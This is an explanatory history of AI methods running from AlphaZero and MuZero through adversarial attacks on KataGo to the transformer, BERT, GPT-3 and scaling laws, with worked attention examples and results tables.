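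*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which dropped the symmetry trick and the 55% test. AlphaZero updated one network continuously and trained it to predict the expected result, with a draw counting as 0. It used the same settings for chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), except for the amount of exploration noise. As with DQN, each game had its own separately trained network.

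AlphaZero then played 100 games against a leading program in each game, with a minute per move.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days | 60 | – | 40 |

In training, AlphaZero passed Stockfish's rating after four hours and Elmo's after less than two. It used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip.

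The chess result was the most surprising, because programmers had been refining chess programs for decades. Stockfish combined a hand-tuned scoring formula with a search of 70 million positions a second. AlphaZero searched 80,000 a second, about 900 times fewer, though evaluating each position took much more arithmetic. Its network concentrated the search on promising lines of play, and AlphaZero gained more from extra time per move than Stockfish did.

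The match conditions may have favored AlphaZero somewhat. Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined, and it had a fixed minute per move, so it could not save time for difficult positions. AlphaZero was clearly the stronger program under these conditions. In another 1,200 games, which began from 12 openings popular with human players, it won 290, drew 886 and lost 24.

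The Go result was more modest than it looks, because AlphaZero's opponent was the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, not the much stronger one trained for 40. AlphaZero's contribution was to show that the training loop did not depend on anything specific to Go.

### MuZero: planning without the rules

AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out which position each move would produce. Outside games there is often no exact rulebook to consult. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, learned a substitute from experience. It has three learned functions:

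- The representation function h turns what the program has observed, such as a board or recent screens, into a list of numbers called the hidden state, s₀.
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and gives move probabilities and a value, like AlphaZero's network.

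To assess move a followed by reply b, MuZero computes s₀ = h(board), s₁ from g(s₀, a) and s₂ from g(s₁, b), then evaluates s₂ with f. The tree search otherwise works much as in AlphaZero, but it runs on hidden states and never constructs the future board.

Training starts from a point in recorded play and applies g to each of the next five actions. At each step, the loss compares the predicted reward with the reward received, the predicted value with the later result, and the predicted move probabilities with those the search had found. The loss does not require the hidden state to describe the board or the screen. Earlier methods had often tried to predict future screens pixel by pixel, which uses most of a network's capacity on detail irrelevant to choosing an action. MuZero's model is a restricted kind of world model that predicts only what the search uses.

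With this model, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. In Go, the model still worked well when the search ran for 10 seconds per move, a hundred times longer than in training.

The same algorithm also learned to play 57 Atari games, the domain where DQN had been tested. MuZero's median score was 2,041% on the human scale used for DQN. The best earlier method, R2D2, which learned action values without planning, had scored 1,921%, and MuZero beat it on 42 of the games. MuZero trained on 20 billion frames per game, equivalent to over ten years of play at normal speed. A second version reused old games by searching their positions again with the newest network. It scored 731% after 200 million frames per game, roughly the 38 days of play DQN had used, while the best earlier method with that much data had scored 431%.

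MuZero failed on some Atari games, which its median score does not show. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, as DQN had, because a model learned from experience cannot predict rewards that the program has never found.

Extra simulations during play also helped less in Atari than in Go. They raised scores only slightly, and the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations. But search mattered a great deal during training. When Schrittwieser's team kept the network but replaced the search-based targets with Q-learning, the kind of update DQN used, the agent learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and ended with a much lower score. So the gain came largely from policy improvement, the same loop that had worked in Go.

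### The conditions the method needs

Only MuZero's search worked without the rules, although the whole system is sometimes described as learning without them. A game program still produced each new screen or board, listed the legal moves in the actual position and reported the score. Every system in the series relied on a program to do these three things.

The first is simulated experience that is quick to generate. Someone who played ten games of Go a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, while AlphaGo Zero played 29 million in its longer training run. In *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (Axios, 2017), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos regarded the number of games the program could play against itself as an advance. Robots, factories and medical trials cannot generate experience nearly this fast.

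Exact outcomes are just as important, because millions of games are useful only if a program can score them without human help and without mistakes that training would amplify. Human rules for Go leave the result unclear if a game stops before the borders of the territories are settled, so AlphaGo Zero trained under a precise computer version of the rules.

The method also needs a fixed set of actions, so that the network can assign a probability to each and the search can count how often it tries each one. Go has 361 points plus the option to pass, and Atari games have at most 18 joystick actions. Writing a paragraph or designing an experiment has no comparable short list of actions. In mathematics, software can check a formal proof exactly, and DeepMind later built AlphaProof on that basis.

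The board games were also two-player contests in which both sides see everything. Self-play therefore supplied an opponent of equal strength at every stage, and the search did not have to account for hidden information. According to the MuZero paper, the method does not directly address games such as poker, where players cannot see each other's cards.

In 2019 two systems reached the top level in games that break some of these conditions. DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, in which players build and command armies, and OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a contest between two teams of five. Both games run in real time and hide much of the map. The number of possible actions is very large because each action combines a unit, a command and a target. In both systems, a trained network chose actions directly, without tree search, and used an LSTM to retain what it had seen.

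AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games. It then trained in a "league" of agents, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. It reached Grandmaster rank, above 99.8% of ranked human players. OpenAI Five used no human games, but its designers added rewards for intermediate achievements such as collecting gold, since the final result comes only after thousands of actions. It beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in a version of the game with a restricted choice of characters.

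These systems therefore worked without search or full information, and AlphaStar did not learn from scratch either. Both still relied on a fast simulator and games with a clear winner, which suggests that those two conditions were harder to do without than AlphaGo's tree search.

### How weak opponents beat KataGo

Lee Sedol's win in game four showed that a very strong program could have a serious weakness. Researchers later searched systematically for such weaknesses in KataGo, a free Go program that David Wu released in 2019. KataGo uses AlphaZero-style training with several refinements and is stronger than any human player.

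Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. It learned by playing a frozen copy of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Like any player, the adversary could only place stones or pass.

The first successful adversary tricked KataGo into passing when the computer scoring rules gave the adversary more points. It was trained with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. These wins could be dismissed as a scoring technicality, and a simple restriction on passing stopped the attack completely.

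The team then attacked the repaired program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the ring is captured, often until the last move. The original KataGo lost 97% of its games to this adversary when using 4,096 simulations per move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans. It still lost 72% of 50 test games with 10 million simulations per move, which can take over an hour.

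But the adversary loses to human amateurs. It wins by exploiting one mistake, not by being better at Go. People can learn to do this too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer assistance. He even won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone.

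These results are evidence against expecting self-play to produce a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Idealised versions of self-play approach such a strategy, but real training visits only a tiny fraction of positions, and two copies of the same network share the same errors. If neither copy has learned to attack a ring of stones, training does not discourage either from building one.

Wu responded by starting a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary won none of 50 games against one of the resulting networks. After more training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 simulations per move, using a slightly different ring.

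In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether stronger defences would hold. They first attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on many more ring positions. One new adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. Another exploited a different weakness in the December 2023 version, which would give away two stones and then be unable to recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations per move, but was less effective when KataGo searched more.

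The team also had KataGo and an adversary take turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries almost every time, but the last adversary still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 simulations. Another adversary, trained separately with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defended KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations. It won only 4% when KataGo used 4,096, so the defence did make attacks harder.

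A third test examined whether convolutional networks caused the weakness. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large rings. Tseng's team trained a Go program that instead used a vision transformer, an image-processing relative of the networks behind language models. The program reached the level of top professionals but still lost 78% of its games against a ring attack, so convolution is not the explanation. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, but they could not rule out a more general problem with deep networks, because every program they attacked used both self-play and a deep network.

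The tests do favour the attacker in some ways. It can query KataGo's network as often as it likes, and KataGo cannot learn during a match, whereas a human champion would probably not fall for the same trick twice. But a novice can learn to defend against the rings after a short explanation, while KataGo remained vulnerable to new variants after training on many examples. Both teams suggest that training against a varied population, as in AlphaStar's league, might work better than self-play, though it would require more computation. Neither team tested this on KataGo.

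## The transformer, 2017: replacing recurrence with attention

The transformer came from research on machine translation. In 2014 a typical neural translation system consisted of two recurrent networks, usually LSTMs or similar networks. The first, called the encoder, compressed the source sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and the second, called the decoder, generated the translation from that list.

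This design was slow to train because recurrent networks have to process tokens in order. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a primer, notes that the same restriction applies when training works backwards through the network to compute the slopes for gradient descent. Training time therefore grows with the length of the text, however many processors there are. A program can process many sentences in parallel, but long sentences take up more memory, so fewer fit at once.

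Recurrence also made it hard to connect distant words. In "The keys that I left on the kitchen table are missing", the verb "are" is plural because its subject is "keys", eight words earlier. A recurrent network has to keep track of the plural subject through eight updates of its memory. In training, the correction for a wrong verb has to travel back through the same eight updates, and it can shrink at each one.

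### Attention in recurrent networks, 2014

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed-length list was a bottleneck, since a sentence of 50 words had to fit into the same space as one of five. Their encoder instead kept a separate list of numbers for every source word. Before writing each word of the translation, the decoder compared its current state with each of these lists and gave every source word a score. The softmax function turned the scores e₁, e₂ and so on into weights:

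weight of word j = exp(eⱼ) / (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + …)

The weights are all positive and add up to 1. The decoder then used them to take a weighted average of the source words' lists of numbers, an operation called attention, and used the result to choose the next word. When the system translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it put the most weight on "Area" while writing "zone", then moved back through the English phrase one word at a time. The scoring function was a small network trained with the rest of the system on pairs of translated sentences, without labels showing which words correspond.

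Translation researchers usually measure quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. After both had trained on English–French sentences of up to 50 words, the system with attention scored 26.8 and the same kind of system without it scored 17.8. The gap was widest on long sentences. One test sentence described a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The system without attention turned this into "based on his state of health", while the one with attention translated it correctly.

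Attention removed the bottleneck between encoder and decoder, but both were still recurrent and slow to train. By 2017 some groups had replaced recurrence with convolution, which processes all positions at once. But a convolutional layer connects only neighbouring words, so linking distant ones takes several layers.

### Queries, keys and values

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, June 2017) introduced the transformer, which used neither recurrence nor convolution. Jakob Uszkoreit of Google, one of the eight researchers, had proposed letting the words of a sentence exchange information through attention alone. In this self-attention, each position in a text takes a weighted average of information from every position, including itself.

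Each token enters the layer as a list of numbers, or vector. The layer multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to produce three new vectors:

- The query determines which other tokens this position will draw on.
- The key determines how strongly other positions will draw on this one.
- The value is the information that they receive when they do.

To score a pair of tokens, the layer takes the dot product of one token's query and the other's key, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. It divides each score by √d, where d is the length of the key, applies softmax and averages the values with the resulting weights. If the rows of the matrices Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, the whole calculation is:

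softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Take the sentence "The dog barked", with vectors of only two numbers. (All the numbers are invented. A trained network would have learned the matrices that produce them.)

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| dog | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| barked | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

The query of "barked" is (2, 1). Its dot product with the key of "The" is 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, with the key of "dog" it is 4, and with its own key it is 2. Division by √2 gives 0.71, 2.83 and 1.41. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.09, 0.73 and 0.18, so "barked" draws mostly on "dog". Its output is 0.09 × (1, 0) + 0.73 × (0, 1) + 0.18 × (1, 1) = (0.27, 0.91). The same steps for every token give:

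| Token | Weight on "The" | Weight on "dog" | Weight on "barked" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | (0.75, 0.50) |
| dog | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | (0.50, 0.75) |
| barked | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.18 | (0.27, 0.91) |

No row depends on another row's result, so a processor can compute them all at once. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from spreading too far apart. If the numbers in queries and keys vary independently around 0 with a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of d. In the 2017 model d was 64, so without the division, scores would typically differ by 8 or more. A token that scores 8 above another gets about 3,000 times its weight. Softmax would then put nearly all the weight on one token, and small changes in the scores would hardly affect the result, so gradient descent would have almost no slope to follow.

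### The other parts

A single attention calculation produces one set of weights per token, but a word may need several kinds of information. A verb, for instance, has both a subject and an object. The transformer therefore runs several attention calculations, called heads, side by side, each with its own matrices, and combines their outputs. The standard 2017 model had eight heads in each attention layer. Each worked with vectors of 64 numbers instead of the full 512, so eight heads required about as much computation as one full-sized head. When Vaswani and colleagues inspected a trained model, they found that different heads did different things. Several linked "making" to "more difficult" later in the sentence, and two appeared to link "its" to the noun it referred to.

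Attention by itself does not account for word order. With the parts described so far, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would give the same three output vectors in a different order. The transformer therefore starts by adding to each token's vector a second vector that depends only on the token's position. Its entries are the values of sine and cosine waves at that position. The shortest wave repeats about every 6 tokens and the longest about every 63,000, so every position gets a distinctive combination.

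Each attention layer is followed by a feed-forward layer, an ordinary two-layer network that processes each position separately. It expands the position's 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and reduces the result to 512 again. Attention moves information between positions, and the feed-forward layer then transforms it. Based on the layer sizes, the feed-forward layers hold about 25 million of the standard model's 65 million weights, more than the roughly 19 million in the attention layers.

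Each of these layers adds its output to its input through a residual connection, as in AlphaGo Zero. This gives gradients a direct route back through the network. After the addition, layer normalisation rescales the numbers at each position so that they stay at a similar scale from layer to layer.

The full translation model stacked six encoder blocks and six decoder blocks. The decoder had an extra attention layer, which took its queries from the translation so far and its keys and values from the source sentence. This layer served the same purpose as attention in the 2014 system.

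During training, the decoder receives the whole correct translation as input, so unrestricted attention would let it copy the next token instead of predicting it. The transformer prevents this with a mask that sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity, so softmax gives them a weight of zero. In the example, "The" could then attend only to itself, while "dog" would put a weight of 0.33 on "The" and 0.67 on itself. The weights for "barked" would stay the same because no words come after it.

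With the mask in place, the network predicts the next token at every position in one pass, so during training a text of 1,000 tokens gives about 1,000 predictions to learn from at once. The finished model loses this advantage when it writes. It has to produce one token at a time, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next.

### Attention and recurrence compared

Vaswani and colleagues compared layer types on three measures. In the formulas, n is the number of tokens, d is now the length of each token's vector, and k is the number of neighbouring tokens that a convolution covers. The formulas omit constant factors and, for attention, the multiplications that produce the queries, keys and values.

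| Layer | Operations per layer | Steps that must run in order | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n² × d | Constant | Constant |
| Recurrent | n × d² | n | n |
| Convolutional | k × n × d² | Constant | logₖ(n), at best |

For a sentence of 50 tokens with representation dimension d = 512, a self-attention layer needs about 1.3 million operations and a recurrent layer about 13 million. The counts are equal at 512 tokens. At 5,120 tokens, self-attention needs ten times as many operations as the recurrent layer, although it can still do them in parallel.

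Needing fewer sequential steps is the clearest advantage, because it follows directly from the design. The argument about path length is less certain. It holds that a network learns a connection between two words more easily if information passes through fewer steps between them. Tang, Müller and colleagues (2018) tested this on English–German translation in *Why Self-Attention?*. They gave each system a correct German sentence and a copy in which the verb had the wrong number, such as a plural verb with a singular subject, and checked which the system rated more probable.

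When more than ten words separated subject and verb, the transformer was right 97.1% of the time, a strong recurrent system 96.3%, a simpler LSTM system 95.1% and a convolutional system 84.9%. At distances of 13 words or more, the strong recurrent system did at least as well as the transformer. The convolutional system had shorter paths than either recurrent system and still did worst, so short paths alone do not explain the transformer's better translations. The transformer was distinctly better at choosing the right meaning of an ambiguous word, such as the German "Schlange", which can mean a snake or a queue. The recurrent systems Tang's team tested also used attention between encoder and decoder, and the tests covered only single sentences. The results therefore provide little evidence about connections across thousands of words, where a recurrent system must fit much more into a memory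 of fixed size.

### The quadratic cost

The n² in the table is the main drawback of self-attention. Every token needs a score for every other token, so a text twice as long needs four times as many scores. Each head computes a million scores for 1,000 tokens and 10 billion for 100,000. Bahdanau and colleagues had noticed the problem in 2014 but considered it minor for translation, where most sentences have 15 to 40 words. A transformer's memory use also grows as it writes, because it has to keep the keys and values of all the earlier tokens, whereas an LSTM's memory stays the same size. Vaswani and colleagues suggested limiting attention to nearby tokens in long texts, which makes the number of scores proportional to n but lengthens the paths again.

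Another remedy is to remove the softmax or replace it with a simpler function. Without softmax and the division by √d, the output for "barked" in the example is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its raw score: 1 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (3, 6). The program can get the same result by multiplying each value by its key to make a small matrix, adding these matrices up as the tokens arrive, and then multiplying the sum by the query. For these three tokens, the sum has the rows (1, 1) and (3, 0), and multiplying it by the query (2, 1) again gives (3, 6). Those four numbers replace all the stored keys and values, however long the text is, so the total computation grows only in proportion to n.

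The drawback is that a fixed-size memory fills up. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) shows that once a text has more tokens than a key has numbers, the stored items start to interfere with each other. Full attention avoids this by storing every key and value separately.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-invented the LSTM, claims priority based on this simplified form of attention. In the early 1990s he described a network that learned to write such sums of products into the weights of a second network, and Schlag and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent apart from a normalising step. His claim is sound for attention without softmax, but the 2017 transformer used softmax, along with multiple heads, feed-forward layers and a design that trained quickly on modern processors.

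### The translation results

Vaswani and colleagues trained a base and a big transformer for each language pair, using about 4.5 million English–German and 36 million English–French sentence pairs. On one machine with eight P100 GPUs, the base model took 12 hours to train and the big model, with 213 million weights, took three and a half days. They estimated training compute by multiplying the training time by the number of GPUs and each GPU's approximate speed, so the figures below are rough.

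| System | BLEU, English–German | BLEU, English–French | Training compute, German (FLOP) | Training compute, French (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM system | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Best convolutional system | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Several convolutional systems combined | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
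| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The German result was more impressive than the French one. The base model beat every earlier system, including combinations of several networks, with about a third of the compute of the least compute-intensive rival. The big model added another point but used as much compute as Google's LSTM system. In French, the transformer used about a sixth of the LSTM system's compute, but its lead in quality was smaller and less certain. The NIPS conference version of the paper gives the French score as 41.0, slightly below the combined convolutional systems. The abstract and results table of the later preprint give 41.8.

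The team also changed parts of the base model one at a time and measured English–German BLEU on a separate set of sentences.

| Version | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Base model (8 heads, 6 layers) | 25.8 |
| 1 head | 24.9 |
| 32 heads | 25.4 |
| 2 layers | 23.7 |
| No dropout | 24.6 |
| Learned position vectors instead of waves | 25.7 |
| Feed-forward layers twice as wide | 26.2 |
| Big model | 26.4 |

Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers in the network to zero during training, which discourages memorising. Of these changes, depth mattered most, and the choice of position vectors hardly mattered. Larger models were generally better, but a version with eight layers scored only 25.5.

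None of these tests restored recurrence while keeping everything else the same, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from removing it. The AlphaGo team had tested its system more directly, by switching off each network in turn. In *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018), Chen, Firat and colleagues at Google gave an LSTM system several of the transformer's training techniques and multiple attention heads, and it slightly outscored the big transformer in both languages. But it needed twice as many GPUs to train in a similar time, which fits the view that the transformer's main advantage was efficient training.

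*Attention Is All You Need* drew modest conclusions. Vaswani and colleagues claimed that their model was the first of its kind to rely entirely on attention, trained faster than recurrent or convolutional designs, and achieved the best results on two translation tasks. They also tried the transformer on parsing, or working out a sentence's grammatical structure, where it came close to the best specialised systems with little adjustment. They planned to apply attention to images, audio and video, and to generate output less sequentially. They did not mention general AI or predict that much larger versions would gain new abilities.

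### Text, images and proteins

Later systems often used only part of the translation model. OpenAI's first GPT, from 2018, kept the masked decoder and predicted the next token. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used the encoder instead, in which every position can draw on words on both sides. Next-token prediction would be trivial for such a network, because the next token is already in its input. Devlin's team at Google therefore selected 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them and trained the network to recover the originals from the surrounding text.

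BERT learned in two stages. Pretraining used 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, with no labels. The team then added one small output layer for each task, such as finding the answer to a question in a passage, and briefly trained the whole network on labelled examples. This stage, called fine-tuning, took at most an hour on one Cloud TPU. BERT set new records on eleven language tasks. It scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, compared with 72.8 for GPT. A smaller BERT with the same number of weights as GPT also beat it, by 79.6 to 75.1 on a slightly different average. These two networks were nearly identical apart from the mask, but BERT had also trained on more text, so not all of that difference comes from seeing the words on both sides.

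Pretraining helped most where labelled data was scarce. One GLUE task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, had only 2,500 training examples, and the larger BERT reached 70% accuracy on it, compared with GPT's 56%. The same pretrained network could now serve many tasks that had each needed their own design. DQN and AlphaZero, by contrast, had needed a new network for each game.

Attention was harder to apply to images because the number of scores grows with the square of the number of tokens. A 224 by 224 picture has about 50,000 pixels, and attention between all of them would take 2.5 billion scores per head. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues cut images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and treated each patch as a token. The same picture then has 196 tokens and needs about 38,000 scores per head. Their Vision Transformer matched or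 beat the best convolutional networks at classifying images and took substantially less compute to train.

It did so only after pretraining on a very large number of images. A convolutional network has built-in assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A transformer has to learn most of this from data. With enough data this is little disadvantage, and the lack of built-in assumptions about images or language lets the same design work for both.

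AlphaFold 2 applied attention to biology, predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. DeepMind presented it in 2020 and described it in *Nature* the following year. In the 2020 CASP contest, where research groups predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, it was far more accurate than any other entry. Many of its predictions came close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements.

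AlphaFold 2 used a different method from AlphaGo, though it is often presented as following from it because the two have similar names and came from the same company. It learned mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that biologists had worked out over decades. It used supervised learning, in which a network trains on examples with known answers, as AlphaGo's policy network had done with human moves. It did not use self-play, rewards from trial and error, or tree search.

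The core of the network used attention to compare the protein's sequence with those of related proteins from other species and to exchange information between pairs of amino acids. The comparison is useful because two amino acids that touch in the folded protein often change together in evolution. As part of its training, the network filled in hidden amino acids, much as BERT fills in hidden words. DeepMind also added some of the system's own predictions to the training data, but selected them by the network's confidence, whereas AlphaGo Zero's games were scored by exact rules.

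## GPT-3, 2020, and how much of the gain came from the transformer

OpenAI's first GPT, the masked decoder of 2018, had 117 million weights, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. OpenAI changed the architecture very little between the two. GPT-2 applied layer normalisation before each layer instead of after it, and GPT-3 limited attention to nearby tokens in every other layer. All three models learned by predicting the next token.

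| Model | Year | Weights | Layers | Maximum input (tokens) | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2018 | 117 million | 12 | 512 | About 7,000 books |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 48 | 1,024 | 8 million web pages |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 96 | 2,048 | 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web |

Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, more than 10,000 times as many as the big translation transformer of 2017.

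The first GPT, like BERT, needed fine-tuning for each task. GPT-2 could attempt some tasks without it. For example, it would write a rough summary when given an article followed by "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read"). GPT-3 could often pick up a task from a few examples in its input, which OpenAI called in-context learning.

### In-context learning

If the input is "heavy: light, wet: dry, early:", the likely continuation is "late", because the earlier pairs are opposites. If the input is "heavy: lourd, wet: mouillé, early:", the likely continuation is "tôt", the French for "early". The model's weights are the same in both cases, and nobody has trained it on either list. The earlier pairs affect the answer only through attention, which lets the last position use information from them. Next-token prediction trains this ability because the web has many glossaries, price lists and quizzes,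 where earlier entries help predict the next one.

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, measured the effect on many tasks. GPT-3 was right on three-digit addition 34% of the time with no examples, 66% with one and 80% with dozens. The team searched the training text for 2,000 of the test sums and found only 17, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. But it was right only 9% of the time on five-digit addition, so it had not fully learned the general method either.

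The team left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it already met in training. The addition scores fit both views, since the examples could help just by showing what the user wants. Either way, in-context learning is not continual learning, because the examples do not change the weights and the model retains nothing from them when it starts the next text.

### Scaling laws

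OpenAI had evidence in advance that a much larger model would predict text better. Four months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, described how a transformer's loss depends on its size, its training text and its training compute. They trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, not counting those that represent tokens and positions. When text and training time were plentiful, the loss followed a simple formula, in which N is the number of weights:

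L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters, N, multiplied the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whether the network was small or large. Similar formulas held for the amount of text and for compute. A tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%.

For a network the size of GPT-2, the formula gives a loss of 2.30, which corresponds to a typical probability of 10% for the correct next token. For a network the size of GPT-3, it gives 1.60, or 20%. The second figure is an extrapolation to a network over 100 times larger than any in the experiments. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign that the trend was flattening, though they noted that it must eventually flatten because real text is never fully predictable.

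The shape of the network had little effect on its loss. A design with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. Removing layers had hurt performance in the 2017 translation tests, but it had also removed weights. Kaplan's result suggested that OpenAI could improve its models without a new design. This fit Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019, that general methods that exploit more computation tend to win.

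These formulas predict a model's loss but not what it can do. For example, they don't predict the loss at which a network will start to add three-digit numbers.

Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the same text. An LSTM predicted tokens near the start of a passage about as well as a transformer with the same number of weights. But its predictions stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens, while the transformer's kept improving throughout the 1,024-token passage. This matters because in-context learning depends on using information from much earlier in the text. The comparison is also better evidence about long texts than the earlier tests on single sentences.

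### The Chinchilla correction

Training a transformer takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and computing the slopes for gradient descent takes about four more operations per weight. A developer with a fixed amount of compute must therefore choose between a larger network and more text.

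Kaplan's team recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the network larger. With ten times the compute, the network should be 5.4 times larger and train on only 1.9 times as much text. GPT-3 followed this reasoning and was trained on 1.7 tokens per weight.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 networks and reached a different answer. Size and text should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per weight. Their fitted formula for the loss was:

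L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second is the loss from having too few weights, and the third is the loss from having too little text. DeepMind tested the formula by training a model called Chinchilla with roughly the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. The losses below come from putting each model's size and amount of training text into the formula.

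| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little text. Chinchilla, a quarter of the size, beat it on nearly all of DeepMind's tests and took less compute to run.

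*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) summarises several causes that later research found for Kaplan's error. The networks were small, the count of weights left out those that represent tokens, and every run began with the same warm-up, a period of small training steps, which was too long for the smallest networks. The scaling laws correctly predicted that more compute would help, but they were a poor guide to how to use it.

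### Measuring a method in units of compute

GPT-3 combined a new architecture with a huge increase in compute, so its success alone does not show how much each contributed. Researchers compare the two using the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. If an old method needs 10²¹ operations to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 10²⁰, the gain is 10.

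In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated such gains from published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which they or other researchers had tested on standard collections of text. They fitted a formula like Chinchilla's, but treated each year's progress in methods as equivalent to giving every network more weights and more text. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 90% confidence interval of around 2 to 22 months.

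Over nine years, this trend implies that methods in 2023 were about 22,000 times as efficient as those in 2014. Ho and colleagues calculated the figure from 2014, though some later papers apply it to 2012–2023, the years the data covers. The figure extrapolates from a trend measured over shorter periods and smaller differences, since no two models in the data differed in efficiency by even 10,000-fold.

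To find the transformer's share, the team added a factor to the formula that lowered the loss of every transformer by the same percentage. The best fit was 5.4%. Because the loss falls so slowly with compute, an older network would need about ten times as much compute to match a transformer's loss.

The exact figure varies between versions and citations of the paper:

| Figure for the transformer | Where it comes from |
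|---|---|
| 7.2-fold, interval 3.3 to 45.7 | Preprint of March 2024 |
| 9.6-fold, interval 4.3 to 34.5 | Conference version, late 2024 |
| "3x to 46x" | The preprint's interval, rounded, which remains in the conclusion of the conference version |
| About 60-fold | A different comparison, by Hernandez and Brown (2020) |

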